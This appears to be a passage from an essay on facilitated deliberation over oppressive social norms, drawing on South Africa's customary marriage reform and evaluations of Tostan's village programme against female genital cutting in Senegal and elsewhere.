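| A story about an invented wife who wants to visit the clinic | What people think other wives would do, and what they think the neighbours would say | What the speaker does herself, and whether she has ever faced the choice |
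| A map of the places each wife goes alone, goes with someone, or never goes | Restrictions so familiar that nobody mentions them | Why she stays away, which could be distance, cost or fear of attack as well as the rule |
| A chart of how husbands, wives and mothers-in-law spend a day | Who has free time, and whose work depends on a wife staying at home | Tasks done at the same time, seasonal changes, and who decides how the time is spent |
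| Separate groups by age and sex that make the same map or chart | Disagreements between the groups about what happens and what the rule is for | Differences within a group, for instance between rich and poor wives |

The story is especially useful if the facilitator changes one detail at a time. If the group says the invented wife should ask permission, the facilitator can add that the neighbours are away, or that most other wives in the village have stopped asking. If the answer changes, people probably follow the rule because of what they expect from others. If it doesn't, they may regard asking as a moral duty. The facilitator should leave the story unfinished, because an ending in which the wife goes out and is happy, or comes to harm, would suggest what the group is supposed to think. Freire similarly recommends short plays that present a problem without a solution.

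Mosse noticed that influential men can take over a public exercise, so the young wives can draw their map indoors and choose whether to show it to anyone else. Comparing it with a map drawn by their mothers-in-law may be the quickest way to find out whether the two groups agree on what the rule is.

### Whether the facilitator plants the conclusion

A facilitator who tries to raise someone's consciousness may assume that her own is higher. The sociologist Peter Berger applied the charge of false consciousness to consciousness raising itself in the title of a 1975 article for Worldview, *The False Consciousness of "Consciousness Raising"*.

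In *What did we do?* (1984), Blanca Facundo criticises Freire-inspired education, drawing on her experience in a network of adult education projects, mostly for Latino learners, in the United States and Puerto Rico. The staff were convinced from the start that there was oppression in the United States, and their ultimate goal was to become politicised with learners in order to transform society's structure. But learners resisted spending time on anything that distracted them from their immediate, practical goals, and some asked for "real" teachers and homework. Staff tried so hard not to direct anyone that this became a goal in itself, and Facundo asks how non-directive it is to insist on non-directiveness. Facilitators who try not to impose a view can evidently still impose a way of working.

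Freire accepts that investigators arrive with their own values, but says they may not use the investigation to impose them. If a programme fails to respect people's own view of the world, he calls it cultural invasion, even if it is well meant. Educators may still introduce themes nobody else has raised, he says, because they are part of the dialogue, but they must explain why. Valenzano (2025), in *Direttività e dialogo nella pedagogia di Freire*, defends Freire by arguing that direction from the educator is compatible with dialogue.

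This is a reasonable defence of raising new topics, but Freire also makes it too easy to discount people who don't complain. If a group expresses no themes, he calls this a "theme of silence" and treats it as a sign that the group's situation has overwhelmed it. That may be true of frightened young wives, but silence may also have another cause. Freire himself reports Bode's finding that peasants fell silent when the educator steered them towards something that didn't interest them. A facilitator who meets silence should try another picture, or ask people privately, before concluding anything about oppression.

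What the facilitator contributes also matters. She may supply information, such as that the clinic is free or that wives in the next village go there alone. The group can check this, although she may still mislead them by mentioning only facts that count against the rule. She may supply a concept, such as "freedom of movement", which the wives can apply to their own experiences. If she tells them that the rule oppresses them, she has supplied a verdict, and their agreement is poor evidence of what they would have concluded themselves.

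It is hard to give people a concept without also giving them a verdict, because many words imply a judgement. "Harassment" and "confinement" both condemn what they describe. The women had objected to their treatment before they had Farley's phrase "sexual harassment", so the objection did not come from the phrase. When people have not yet objected, the facilitator should wait for them to find their own words. If they have none, she can offer several, including a favourable one such as "protection", and ask which experiences each word fits and which it doesn't.

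Organisers can also record who first mentioned each norm, in what words, and after which question or picture. If the wives mention asking permission only when they see the woman in the doorway, the picture may have suggested it. If they also bring it up while discussing a picture of a market, it is more likely to be their own concern. Freire describes a session in which peasants discussed three different scenes and returned each time to higher wages and the need for a union, which is hard to explain by the choice of picture alone.

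The group should also hear the best case for the norm, preferably from someone who believes it. Freire suggests recording interviews with experts from different schools of thought, then playing them to the group for discussion. Organisers could record a respected mother-in-law arguing that the rule protects young women from gossip and assault, and play it to the wives before they reach a conclusion. The wives would then hear her reasons without her there to see who disagrees.

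If the budget allows, organisers can also have two facilitators with opposite views of the rule run the same session, each with a different group. If both groups make the same complaint, neither facilitator is likely to have suggested it. If only one group makes it, the organisers should compare the recordings and go back to both groups before reporting that the wives object to the rule.

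## Reaching a verdict when people disagree or endorse the norm

Suppose most of the young wives object to asking permission, a few defend it, and one won't say. The group still has to reach a verdict. Organisers and participants should agree beforehand which verdicts are possible and how to choose between them, because once people can see which side is winning, they have a reason to prefer the procedure that helps their own side.

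| Verdict | What it could mean for the wives' rule | What happens to dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Nobody has to ask. | A wife who used the rule as an excuse to avoid unwelcome visits loses it. |
| Reform | Wives say where they are going but don't wait for permission. | Each side gets part of what it wanted, which may not be the part it cared about most. |
| Keep | Everyone still asks. | Objectors have to comply, and the household may now know that they object. |
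| Keep, with a right to opt out | Wives who want to stop asking may do so. | Each objector has to use the right in front of the people who enforce the rule. |
| No decision | The rule continues for now. | Objectors still have to ask, but they can raise the matter again without having lost a vote. |

An opt-out seems fairest to dissenters, but it protects them less from a social norm than from a law. Neighbours can still gossip about a wife who stops asking, and the first to stop will probably face the worst gossip. The opt-out protects wives better if several use it at the same time, or if the mothers-in-law promise publicly not to punish anyone.

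### Consensus, majority, veto and minority report

The choice of decision rule can reverse a verdict even if nobody changes their mind. The South African Law Commission's *Report on Customary Marriages* (1998) cites a quick survey in the town of Empangeni, in which 80% of the women opposed polygyny (the custom that allows a man several wives) and 70% of the men supported it. Suppose that everyone else surveyed took the opposite side, and that 50 women and 50 men who were divided in the same proportions met to decide. They would vote 55 to 45 against polygyny. A meeting of 30 women and 70 men would vote 55 to 45 in favour. If only the women voted, 80% would vote to end it. If the meeting needed consensus, it would reach no decision and polygyny would continue.

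Requiring consensus also puts pressure on the last few dissenters, who may give in just to end the meeting. A majority vote lets them keep disagreeing, but it can leave a small group permanently outvoted on a rule that only its members have to follow.

A veto for those who bear the harm would prevent this. The political theorist Iris Marion Young proposed that oppressed groups should have a veto over policies that affect them directly, such as reproductive rights policy for women. In the village, the permission rule might stay only if most young wives agreed to it in a secret ballot. A group veto is safer for the wives than individual vetoes, because nobody else can tell who blocked the rule. But it overrides the wives who like the rule, and it doesn't make the husbands respect the result.

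A minority report preserves the losing side's reasons without changing the decision. When the Johannesburg Bar Council responded to the South African commission, one of the council's members, N. Cassim, wrote separately. The commission discussed Cassim's suggestion that the state register only a man's first marriage, but rejected it. In a small village, the report should be anonymous.

### Customary marriage in South Africa

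The political theorist Monique Deveaux uses South Africa's reform of customary marriage to argue that the parties to a cultural dispute should settle it by deliberation and bargaining. Before the end of apartheid, the state did not treat marriages by African rites as full marriages, because the husband could take more wives. It also enforced an official version of customary law under which a wife was a legal minor who could not own property or make contracts. In *Liberal Constitutions and Traditional Cultures*, Deveaux (2003) describes how colonial courts and officials drew up this version, which probably exaggerated women's subordination and strengthened the chiefs who cooperated with them.

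In the constitutional negotiations of the early 1990s, traditional leaders wanted customary law to be a separate system that the new Bill of Rights could not override. They particularly feared losing control of land and the inheritance of chieftaincies through the male line. Women's organisations had very little representation in the talks, and in 1992 they formed a coalition across party lines to demand that equality take priority over custom. The 1996 constitution recognised customary law but made it subject to the Bill of Rights.

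The Law Commission then consulted the public about marriage. It received 37 written responses to its first paper and 27 to its second, and held 13 one-day workshops, nine in the provinces and the others for lawyers, trade unionists, traditional leaders and religious leaders. A magistrate had earlier organised 35 workshops in Gauteng, involving 1,185 people. The commission acknowledged that women's organisations and government employees were over-represented at many of its own workshops. *Marriage law will be transformed* (Eveleth, 1996) quotes an earlier complaint from Jenine Hicks of Durban's Community Law Centre that the commission had made proposals before researching rural women's views. The rural women Hicks worked with had told her that polygamy had to end.

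Women's groups and traditional leaders both valued the role of families in marriage. When the commission proposed that adults could marry without their guardians' consent, traditional leaders objected that a marriage joins two families. A gender research group at the University of the Witwatersrand agreed that families had an important role, and the Rural Women's Movement, which opposed polygyny, said that "marrying a family is protective of a woman". The two sides differed more over lobolo, the cattle or money that a groom's family gives the bride's. Most respondents wanted it to be optional, but participants in the traditional leaders' workshop considered a marriage invalid without it.

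The Recognition of Customary Marriages Act of 1998 combined several forms of verdict. It dropped the rule that wives were minors and gave husbands and wives equal status. It reformed divorce by requiring a court to grant it. It kept polygyny, and it did not list lobolo among the requirements for a valid marriage, so couples could in principle marry without it.

Few of the women who responded to the commission supported polygyny. The commission recommended keeping it mainly because a ban would be hard to enforce and the custom seemed to be dying out. It also feared that men would take extra partners informally, leaving those partners and their children without legal protection.

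The commission first proposed a compromise requiring a man to get his first wife's consent before marrying again. It reasoned that only she could have a further marriage forced on her, since later wives choose to join a polygynous marriage. Critics replied that a wife who refused would risk conflict or divorce, and that husbands already treated consulting her as a formality. Some workshops proposed penalties for wives who withheld consent unreasonably, which would have put more pressure on wives to agree. The commission concluded that the consent requirement might be mere "paper law" and dropped it. Instead, as Maithufi explains, the Act provides for a court-approved contract governing a polygynous family's property.

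Courts later had to decide what happens if the husband never makes this contract. In *Ngwenyama v Mayelane & another* (2012), the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa held that his second marriage is still valid. The following year, however, the Constitutional Court found the second marriage in that case invalid for another reason. It held that Tsonga custom, developed in line with the constitution's guarantee of equality, requires the first wife's consent. This in effect restored the veto for Tsonga marriages. The court had asked for evidence about the custom, and people who lived by it gave differing accounts of whether a husband needed his wife's consent or only had to inform her. Lewis (2015) cites the case as evidence that people within a culture contest its rules.

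Women who had married before the Act took effect in 2000 waited longer for equal property rights, because the Act originally left their property under the old customary rules. The Constitutional Court changed this for monogamous marriages in 2008 and for polygynous ones in 2017, but Parliament did not amend the Act until 2021, after the court had refused to give Parliament more time.

Reviews of the courts' record are mixed. In *Recognising form through function in the context of integrating the bride requirement*, Kruuse and Mwambene (2023) recall their earlier finding that the state and courts tended to insist on formal definitions of marriage, which left women inadequately protected. For example, a man's relatives may deny that he married his partner on the grounds that her family did not ceremonially hand her over to his, although the commission had recommended that this ceremony should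 not be essential. Kruuse and Mwambene see a better approach emerging in recent judgments. In a 2017 article, Mwambene argued that courts should apply living customary law, the rules people actually follow. This would avoid some distortions in the official version of customary law, but the commission had found the living rules about relations between husbands and wives vague, contradictory and influenced by patriarchal ideas.

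### What Deveaux concludes from the case

In *A Deliberative Approach to Conflicts of Culture* (2003), Deveaux describes disputes over a norm as conflicts within a culture, and says they have more to do with the practical interests of its factions than with deep moral differences. She therefore recommends aiming for a compromise that people can live with, even if they accept it for different reasons.

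Deveaux (2006), in *Gender and Justice in Multicultural Liberal States*, sets three conditions for a legitimate decision. Nobody may use threats to keep others out of the discussion, everyone with a stake must have a real chance to influence the result, and people must be able to reopen the decision later. Many theorists of deliberation would also exclude arguments that treat women as less than equal. Deveaux would let people make these arguments openly, because the arguments will influence the decision anyway and others need to hear them to answer them. She accepts that the result may be illiberal, and gives South Africa's decision to keep polygyny as an example.

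The case supports her view that bargaining can produce real reforms, since the chiefs accepted much of what they had opposed a few years earlier. But it is weaker evidence for letting affected people decide. They gave their opinions to a commission, which made recommendations to Parliament, and on polygyny the commission and Parliament both went against what most of the women had asked for. The chiefs also knew that the Bill of Rights limited what they could keep, and we can't tell whether they would have made the same concessions without it.

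### When a fair discussion endorses the norm

Suppose most of the young wives say they want to keep the permission rule. There are at least four possible explanations, and different wives may have different reasons.

The rule may not be oppressive in this village. Perhaps everyone, including husbands, tells the household before going out, and nobody is ever refused permission. The organisers can check whether wives miss clinic visits or paid work because of the rule, and what happens to a wife who forgets to ask. If wives miss neither and nothing happens to those who forget, the rule doesn't seem to disadvantage them.

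The wives may instead value something that comes with the rule, such as childcare or their in-laws' protection. The organisers should ask whether the wives would still want the rule if they could have these things without it. Arranging this for a few months and then asking again would be better still, because the wives' predictions may be wrong.

If the wives are afraid to object, a secret ballot should show less support than a show of hands. Their behaviour outside the meeting is also evidence. Deveaux argues that quiet evasion and reinvention of a custom should count when people judge its legitimacy, especially where open criticism is dangerous. If half the wives who endorse the rule regularly invent errands to get around it, the organisers should not take the endorsement at face value.

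The discussion may also have failed for reasons other than fear, for instance because three people did most of the talking. The organisers can repeat it with another facilitator and include some women who have lived without the rule. If the wives reach the same conclusion for reasons they can explain, it is less likely to be the result of a flawed discussion.

### Recognition and piety

These explanations are harder to separate when the norm itself provides what people value. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* (2020) discusses women who earn money through small loans but still prefer to be subordinate to men. Khader calls a version of this the "self-subordination social recognition paradox". A wife gains her community's respect by deferring to her husband, and her new income doesn't replace that respect. Some women only pretend to defer, to keep both the income and the respect.

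The essay argues that neither Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences nor Baber's account of sensible choices explains these women well. They aren't simply resigned to having little, but they aren't calmly calculating either, since a life of pretence makes it hard for them to tell a choice from a rationalisation. This is a philosophical interpretation and doesn't show how many borrowers feel this way, but it suggests that giving women an income doesn't fully test what they want. Organisers should also ask whether a wife would still defer if her neighbours respected her just as much when she didn't.

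If she says no, she can't solve the problem alone, because she can't change what her neighbours respect. A group can change this if enough members agree to stop thinking less of women who go out without asking permission. Some Senegalese villages used a similar approach to abandon female genital cutting.

A woman may also value a norm for reasons that have little to do with her neighbours. In *Politics of Piety* (2005), the anthropologist Saba Mahmood describes women she studied in Cairo in the mid-1990s who met in mosques to teach one another about Islam. They tried to become modest, patient and shy, which many feminists would see as training for subordination. One woman told Mahmood that she was not naturally shy and used to think that acting shy would be hypocritical. She then decided that God required shyness, and that she could acquire it by behaving shyly.

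Mahmood objects to the assumption that women exercise agency only when they resist norms. The women she studied worked hard to follow theirs, and some attended lessons against their husbands' wishes. They lived in a large city where they could see other women live differently. Fear and ignorance therefore seem poor explanations for what they wanted. But offering them the benefits of modesty without the norm would not help, because they regarded modest behaviour as part of being a modest person.

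It seems right to accept such a woman's verdict for her own life. But Mahmood does not claim that the norms are harmless, and she studied women who had chosen to join the movement. We can infer little from their endorsement about a neighbour whose family makes her dress or behave the same way.

### When somebody else bears the cost

People can accept a disadvantage for themselves but not for someone who had no say. C. R. M. Dlamini, a law professor who defended polygyny to the South African commission, argued that a woman should be free to give up her right to equal treatment if she thinks a polygynous marriage is in her interest. His argument is reasonable for a woman who knowingly becomes a second wife, but it doesn't apply to a first wife who never agreed to share her husband, or to the second wife's children, who by custom had weaker claims to inherit.

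The argument is weakest when the person harmed is a young child. In the case from *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, marrying off her ten-year-old daughter may be the mother's best option, but the girl has to live with the husband. Even if every mother in a village endorsed such marriages after a perfectly fair discussion, their endorsement would not count as their daughters' consent.

The South African commission treated children differently from adults for this reason. One version of its 1997 draft bill would have set the minimum age for marriage at 18 for men but 15 for women. In its final report, the commission recommended 18 for both, with limited exceptions, and said that parents must use their power to consent only in the child's best interests. When participants at a workshop in KwaZulu-Natal asked whether families had legitimate interests too, the commission answered that the child's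 interests were paramount.

Because future brides can't take part, village organisers can ask women who married as children to describe the experience, hold a separate session for older girls, and give one participant the job of arguing for people who are absent. They should be especially cautious about irreversible harm. A girl who marries can't get back the years she spent married instead of at school, whereas a girl who wears a veil can take it off when she is older, if her family lets her.

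Norms among adults affect other people too. If most wives go on asking permission, a wife who stops will look more defiant. This alone doesn't seem a good enough reason to overrule the majority, because almost any widely shared way of life makes the alternatives look odd. The case for interfering is much stronger if people punish her for stopping.

### Whether outsiders should set limits

Some philosophers would limit what a group may decide. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), Susan Moller Okin points out that many customs that minority groups want to protect concern marriage, children and the home, where men's control over women is often greatest. A state that leaves these matters to the group may therefore increase the power of the group's male leaders. Okin also wants young women in particular to take part in negotiations over group rights, because older women often come to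 help enforce the existing rules.

A state that protects a minority from the majority can leave some of the minority's members less protected than other citizens. The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar calls this problem the "paradox of multicultural vulnerability". In a 1978 case that Deveaux discusses, the US Supreme Court let the Santa Clara Pueblo keep a rule that denied membership to the children of women, but not of men, who married outside the group.

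Shachar proposes dividing authority between the group and the state so that neither controls everything. A religious or customary authority might decide who is married, while the state decides how to divide property after a divorce. If one authority fails someone, that person could turn to the other. South Africa's experience suggests that whoever decides whether a woman was married can still leave her with nothing, because she can claim a share of the marital property only if she was married.

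Deveaux replies to Okin and other liberal critics that such limits put the state back in charge of judging other people's customs. Bans may also drive a custom out of sight, where women have less protection, and they take no account of women who defend it. Organisers do not give the young wives a real say if they plan to overrule any verdict they dislike.

However, Deveaux also accepts some limits. She would prohibit customs that cause serious physical harm or require outright coercion, and her rule against threats restricts how a group may reach its decision. So she disagrees with Okin mainly about how many customs the state, rather than the group, should decide on. It also matters who asks for the limits. In South Africa, Black women's organisations were among those who fought hardest to make custom subject to the Bill of Rights, so it would be misleading to describe that limit as imposed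 on them by outsiders.

The organisers in the wives' village could reasonably refuse to support any verdict that permits violence or child marriage, or that forces an adult to comply. They should say so before the first session, explain why, and let participants argue with them. If they announce a limit only after the wives have voted to keep the rule, the wives will have good reason to think the organisers had already decided the outcome.

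## A complete case: village classes and public declarations in Senegal

The Senegalese organisation Tostan has taken hundreds of villages through nearly the whole procedure, from recruiting a discussion group to announcing a verdict. Founded in 1991, it runs long courses for adults, most of whom never went to school. Many villages that completed the course then publicly declared that they would abandon female genital cutting, in which someone removes or injures part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. Cutting can cause bleeding, infection and, years later, complications in childbirth. A 2005 survey found that about 28% of Senegalese women had been cut, but between 60% and 78% in the ethnic groups Tostan mainly worked with.

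### From the first class to the declaration

*Values Deliberation & Collective Action* (Cislaghi, Gillespie and Mackie, 2016) describes the course as Tostan ran it around 2010. The course took 30 months, spread over three years. Each village had one class for adults and one for adolescents. Each class had 30 to 40 people and met three times a week for two hours. The village provided a classroom, as well as food and housing for the facilitator, who taught in the local language.

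The first part of the course is called Kobi, a Mandinka word for preparing a field for planting. Participants begin by discussing the future they want for their village, then cover democracy, human rights and problem-solving, followed by hygiene and health. The second part, Aawde ("planting the seed"), covers reading, arithmetic and managing small projects. Because most participants can't read at first, the early sessions are entirely oral and use discussion, theatre, poetry and song. The facilitator connects rights to things people already value, such as caring for children and helping one another.

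In 2001 the course had only four modules, on human rights, problem-solving, hygiene and women's health, and Tostan taught it almost entirely to women. Tostan later put democracy first and involved more men, partly because men had resented being excluded.

Each participant "adopts" a friend or relative and passes on what she learns, a practice known in Wolof as *ndeye dikké*. *The TOSTAN Program* (Diop, Faye and colleagues, 2004) reports that, to reach other villages, facilitators encouraged the leaders of each village to approach two others with which it had family ties. Delegates from the villages then met regularly and, if enough of them agreed, organised a joint declaration.

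In June 2002, representatives of 300 villages made such a declaration at Karcia, in the southern region of Kolda. They said they "firmly decide to abandon" female genital cutting and early marriage. They justified the decision by citing their classes, the testimony of women and of cutters, the views of religious leaders, and the law against cutting that Senegal had passed in 1999. The declaration included no penalties and no way to check whether anyone kept the promise. Some villages added their own measures, such as a chief's threat to prosecute, but most relied on people's reluctance to break their word in front of their neighbours.

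A village could sign the declaration without all its people having deliberated. Of the 300 villages at Karcia, 223 had never had the course. In the villages that had, only 26% of the women who took the course and had heard of the declaration attended it, as did 7% of the other women who had heard of it. Thirteen of the 90 villages that had the course stayed away from the declaration, in some cases because an influential religious leader defended cutting.

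The counts of declarations come from Tostan and its partners, and they record promises, whether or not they were kept. An account of the Karcia ceremony puts the running total at 708 villages. *Replication of the TOSTAN Programme in Burkina Faso* (Diop, Bagde and colleagues, 2003) gives 1,271 communities by December 2003, although the report is dated April of that year.

### Who put cutting on the agenda

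The first declaration took place in July 1997 at Malicounda Bambara, in western Senegal. Diop, Moreau and Benga interviewed people there in 2006 for *Evaluation of the Long-term Impact of the TOSTAN Programme on the Abandonment* (2008). They heard a more complicated account than the one people often tell, in which village women learnt about their rights and decided by themselves to end cutting.

Cutting came up in class because Tostan had included a session on it. One participant recalled that Tostan then proposed an event, with important people and journalists present, where the women would tell the village what they were learning. The women consulted the chief and the imam, who did not object, and performed a play. They told the interviewers they had decided to stop cutting because of what they had learnt about health and rights. But they had announced the decision on behalf of their class,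 not the whole village, and had not expected so much publicity. Neighbours insulted and threatened them and accused them of taking money. Some of the women later felt that Tostan had "duped" them and disappeared once it had what it wanted.

Staff therefore chose the topic and suggested the announcement, while the women made the decision and suffered for it. They kept to it under attack, which is some evidence that they meant it.

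Villagers had more influence over what happened next. A leader from the nearby village of Keur Simbara opposed the women's decision at first. Tostan asked him to discuss it with his relatives, and two weeks later he came back in favour. But people in Keur Simbara married into ten other villages, and a leader there explained that if his village alone gave up cutting, its sons would find no wives and the other villages would reject it. He and the Malicounda women went to persuade the related villages. In Diabougou, people came to blows over the proposal, and the president of the women's group was among its strongest opponents. She eventually changed her mind, and Diabougou hosted the second declaration. By the third declaration, at Medina Cherif, villagers were asking Tostan for a meeting and inviting other villages to it themselves.

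Even so, the course materials already presented cutting as dangerous. In the version used in Burkina Faso, participants weighed the merits of "positive" traditions, such as breastfeeding and infant massage, against the dangers of others, such as early marriage and cutting. The Communication Initiative's *Experience from a Community-based Education Programme in Burkina Faso* quotes a project summary that lists the eradication of cutting among the programme's ultimate goals. A few people in Senegal, including a facilitator, said that a village had to agree to abandon cutting before it could have the course. Diop and her colleagues describe such reports as marginal but point out that such a condition would lead the most resistant villages to exclude themselves.

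### Whether cutting declined

The 2004 study is the most detailed evaluation of the course. The Population Council, a research organisation, compared 20 villages that took the course in 2001 with 20 villages of similar size and ethnic make-up in another part of Kolda. The assignment was not random. Interviewers questioned women and men before the course and about two years later, and asked parents which of their daughters had been cut.

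| Answers from women | Course villages, before | Participants, two years later | Other women in course villages, two years later | Comparison villages, before | Comparison villages, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of cutting | 72% | 16% | 28% | 89% | 60% |
| Would have a daughter cut in future | 71% | 12% | 23% | 89% | 54% |
| Suffered violence themselves in the past year | 41% | 13% | 11% | 42% | 23% |
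| Daughters aged 0–10 not cut | 46% | 60% | 64% | 48% | 48% |
| Daughters aged 5–10 not cut | 21% | 49% | 44% | 20% | 21% |

Approval of cutting fell sharply in the course villages, but it also fell by 29 percentage points in the comparison villages. Tostan's radio programmes reached both areas, and the arrest of some cutters had prompted discussion across the region. The answers about daughters are stronger evidence of the course's effect, because they hardly changed in the comparison villages. They also suggest that the course influenced women who had not attended it, which was the purpose of the adoption system.

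However, the reported change among older girls seems too large, since a girl who has been cut can't become uncut. Girls aged 5 to 10 at the end of the study were roughly 3 to 8, or a little younger, at the start. At the first interview, mothers reported that about 59% of girls aged 2 to 4 and 21% of those aged 5 to 10 were uncut. So even if nobody in the course villages had cut a girl after that, no more than about 40% of the older girls should have been uncut at the end. Mothers overall reported that 47% were. Chance and changes in who was interviewed could explain some of this difference, but some mothers probably also hid the truth. Cutting had become a crime, and one participant said that people were frightened because a whole family nearby had gone to prison.

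The women who took part were also not typical. Many belonged to women's groups, whose members tended to favour change already, and in about half a dozen villages only the chief's family attended. About a third of the women who first expressed interest never joined. In one village, after the facilitator poorly introduced the topic of cutting, the chief demanded that the class close and people talked of destroying the hut where it met. Tostan's director, Molly Melching, co-wrote the evaluation.

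Diop and colleagues also report that some mothers who still wanted their daughters cut were having it done at a younger age. Their figures for the youngest girls offer little support for this. In the course villages, 13% of girls under two had been cut at the start and 12% at the end.

### What remained after several years

In 2006, researchers working for UNICEF surveyed about 900 women in 53 villages where people practised cutting. UNICEF's *Évaluation à long terme du programme de Tostan au Sénégal* (2008) compares villages that had taken the course and made a declaration, villages that had only been associated with a declaration, and villages that were supposed to have had no contact with Tostan. In these last villages, 40% of women had heard of the organisation.

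The survey found no lasting benefit to the health of mothers and children. In the course villages, 61% of mothers had given birth at home, compared with 50% in the comparison villages, and children there were slightly less likely to have had all their vaccinations than children in the comparison villages. The share of girls marrying before 15 fell from 23% to 12% over about ten years in the course villages, but it also fell from 18% to 13% in the comparison villages.

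According to a case study cited by Tostan, the prevalence of cutting "had fallen by more than half in the participating villages" almost a decade after the declarations. Tostan can take credit only for the part of this decline that exceeds any decline in villages that never took the course. The survey also relied on mothers' reports about their daughters, a weakness it shares with the 2004 study.

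The 2008 interviews, with 150 people in 12 villages, help to explain what the promises meant to people. Ten of the villages had taken the course. Most people said that cutting had stopped or become very rare. None of the villages had a working committee to monitor this, and people said they didn't need one because everyone had agreed. But an imam observed that cutting used to involve a big party with singing and dancing, whereas now someone could do it at home without anyone knowing. The study had no comparison villages, and many of those interviewed were leaders, so it can't show how much cutting had declined.

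It does show that attending a declaration could mean very little. The researchers visited two villages that had attended one without first taking the course. Some women there had gone because they heard that a neighbouring village was holding a celebration, and they learnt what it was about only after they arrived. In some villages this started a discussion, but the official count already included them among the villages that had abandoned cutting.

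Tostan's partner Mwangaza Action repeated the course in 23 villages in Burkina Faso, which ended with a declaration in front of 5,000 people. Researchers surveyed these villages and 23 others before and after the course (Population Council, *Burkina Faso*, 2005). *Experience from a community-based education program in Burkina Faso* (Ouoba, Congo and colleagues, 2004) concludes that the course made people significantly more aware of human rights and reproductive health. Most people there already knew that cutting was illegal, and the evaluation describes the course as strengthening existing measures. The replication shows that the course can work in another country, but it does not test whether villagers would condemn cutting without a law against it.

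### What happens in the classroom

Cislaghi, Gillespie and Mackie studied how the course changes people's minds. They filmed eight early sessions in three Senegalese villages in 2010, interviewed participants as the sessions went on, and interviewed them again a year and a half later. They had no comparison group because they were not trying to measure how many people changed.

They describe a process that begins when something in class makes participants question an idea they have taken for granted, such as who may speak in public. Participants discuss the idea repeatedly, arrive at a new understanding, and then try to persuade the rest of the village. Seeing the results can convince people who have not attended. For example, a man who has never heard his wife speak at a meeting might hear her say something useful and find it harder to keep thinking that women shouldn't speak.

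This fits Nussbaum's and Begon's view that people can use some of their values to correct other values they hold. It tells us less about cutting, because the filmed sessions covered democracy and human rights and the study did not cover the health module. In a later chapter, *Long-Term Program Results*, Cislaghi and his colleagues say that other evaluations generally found similar processes and outcomes. But these include the Population Council and UNICEF evaluations, so their agreement doesn't remove the doubts about what mothers reported. Cislaghi also studied the village of Galle Toubaaco, but the *Conclusion* (2021) to that work says he did not stay long enough to see longer-term changes there.

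### Mackie's theory of why families must stop together

Parents can dislike cutting and still have their daughters cut. UNFPA, the United Nations agency for reproductive health, quotes Melching as saying that mothers do it because they want their daughters to be marriageable and accepted. Gerry Mackie, a political scientist who co-wrote the classroom study, developed this idea into a theory in 1996, before the Malicounda declaration.

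Suppose that parents put the harm of cutting at 4 and the loss if their daughter can't marry well at 10. If only 30% of families would accept an uncut bride, the expected loss from leaving her uncut is 10 × 0.7 = 7, so each family does better to cut. If 70% would accept her, the expected loss is 3, and each family does better not to. The two options are equally bad at 60%. Below that point, a family that stops alone does worse, even if all families would prefer that everybody stopped. Above it, the practice should collapse quickly.

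Mackie compared cutting with footbinding in China, where reformers formed associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Families who joined could stop without harming their daughters' marriage prospects. A declaration by villages that intermarry could work the same way. The leader in Keur Simbara had evidently reached a similar conclusion from local experience.

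If the theory is right, a declaration both records a verdict and makes it safe for families to act on it. The theory also explains why a village could keep cutting after its women had privately turned against the practice. But it assumes that families already see cutting as harmful, so it doesn't explain how they come to see it that way. Cislaghi and colleagues report that Mackie later compared programmes in five countries and found that the two most important features of the effective ones were coordination within a community and education that led people to re-examine their values.

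### The test in Sudan

Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and their colleagues tested Mackie's theory in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira and published the results in *Science* in 2015. Under the simple version of the theory, a community should settle with either nearly all families cutting their daughters or nearly none. To avoid relying on what parents said, the researchers checked the feet of girls starting school for henna, which by local custom is applied when a girl is cut.

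The researchers found that rates of cutting ranged from low to high across communities, with no gap in the middle. Families who cut their daughters lived alongside families who didn't. The researchers concluded that cutting in this area was not a norm that forced families to coordinate, and that programmes that assume it is could fail. If families don't all stop cutting at the same point, persuading a majority in public may not change what the others do.

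One reply is that a village may not be the right group to study. If half the families in a village marry among themselves and cut their daughters, and the other half marry among themselves and don't, the village's cutting rate is 50% even though each half fits the theory. Another reply is that families differ in how much they care about health, religion or marriage, so they may influence one another and still behave differently. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test unless researchers identify the marriage groups beforehand. They also weaken the case for expecting a single declaration to change everyone.

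In 2011, the anthropologist Bettina Shell-Duncan and her colleagues reported that marriage was less important to cutting in Senegal and The Gambia than Mackie's theory suggests. Cutting brought a young woman respect and support from other women, including her husband's female relatives, and uncut women could face insults and exclusion. If this explanation is right, families would still find it hard to stop alone, but a promise about sons' marriages would not be enough, because the older women who give or withhold respect would also have to change.

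Vogt, Efferson and their colleagues then tried to use disagreement within communities to change attitudes. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2016, they made versions of a feature-length film about a Sudanese family. In one, relatives argued about whether cutting was right or healthy. In another, they argued about marriage prospects. A third version included both arguments, and a control version included neither. All three versions with arguments initially improved viewers' attitudes towards uncut girls, but only the combined film had an effect that lasted about a week. The experiments measured attitudes, not whether families practised cutting, but they suggest that people can reconsider a norm when they hear others like them disagree about it, whether or not the whole community is ready to stop.

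### Laws and the dispute in The Gambia

Senegal outlawed cutting about a year and a half after the Malicounda declaration, so nearly all the later evidence comes from villages where it was already illegal. In national surveys, the share of women who had been cut was about 28% in 2005 and 25% in 2019. These figures provide little evidence about whether the declarations lasted, because most of the women were past the usual age for cutting before their villages could have made one.

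The Gambia, which Senegal almost surrounds, banned cutting in 2015 under its authoritarian president Yahya Jammeh. About 73% of Gambian women had been cut, according to a 2019–20 survey. The first convictions came only in 2023, when a court fined three women. A prominent imam helped pay the fines. The following year a member of parliament introduced a bill to repeal the ban. Supporters of the bill said the ban violated their religion and culture, while women's organisations and survivors of cutting campaigned to keep it. Parliament rejected the bill in July 2024, and opponents of the ban took their case to the Supreme Court in 2025.

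The dispute shows that a legal ban can settle little among the people it governs. Gambians who defend cutting can say that Jammeh imposed the ban, which would be harder to say of a decision their own village had made. But the survivors who defended the ban are affected people too, and a girl whose village has not decided to stop cutting may have no other protection. The Karcia villagers cited Senegal's law as one of their reasons, and when the Population Council asked what would sustain their decision, 83% of the male participants wanted the authorities to enforce it.

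### Whether villagers identified the harm

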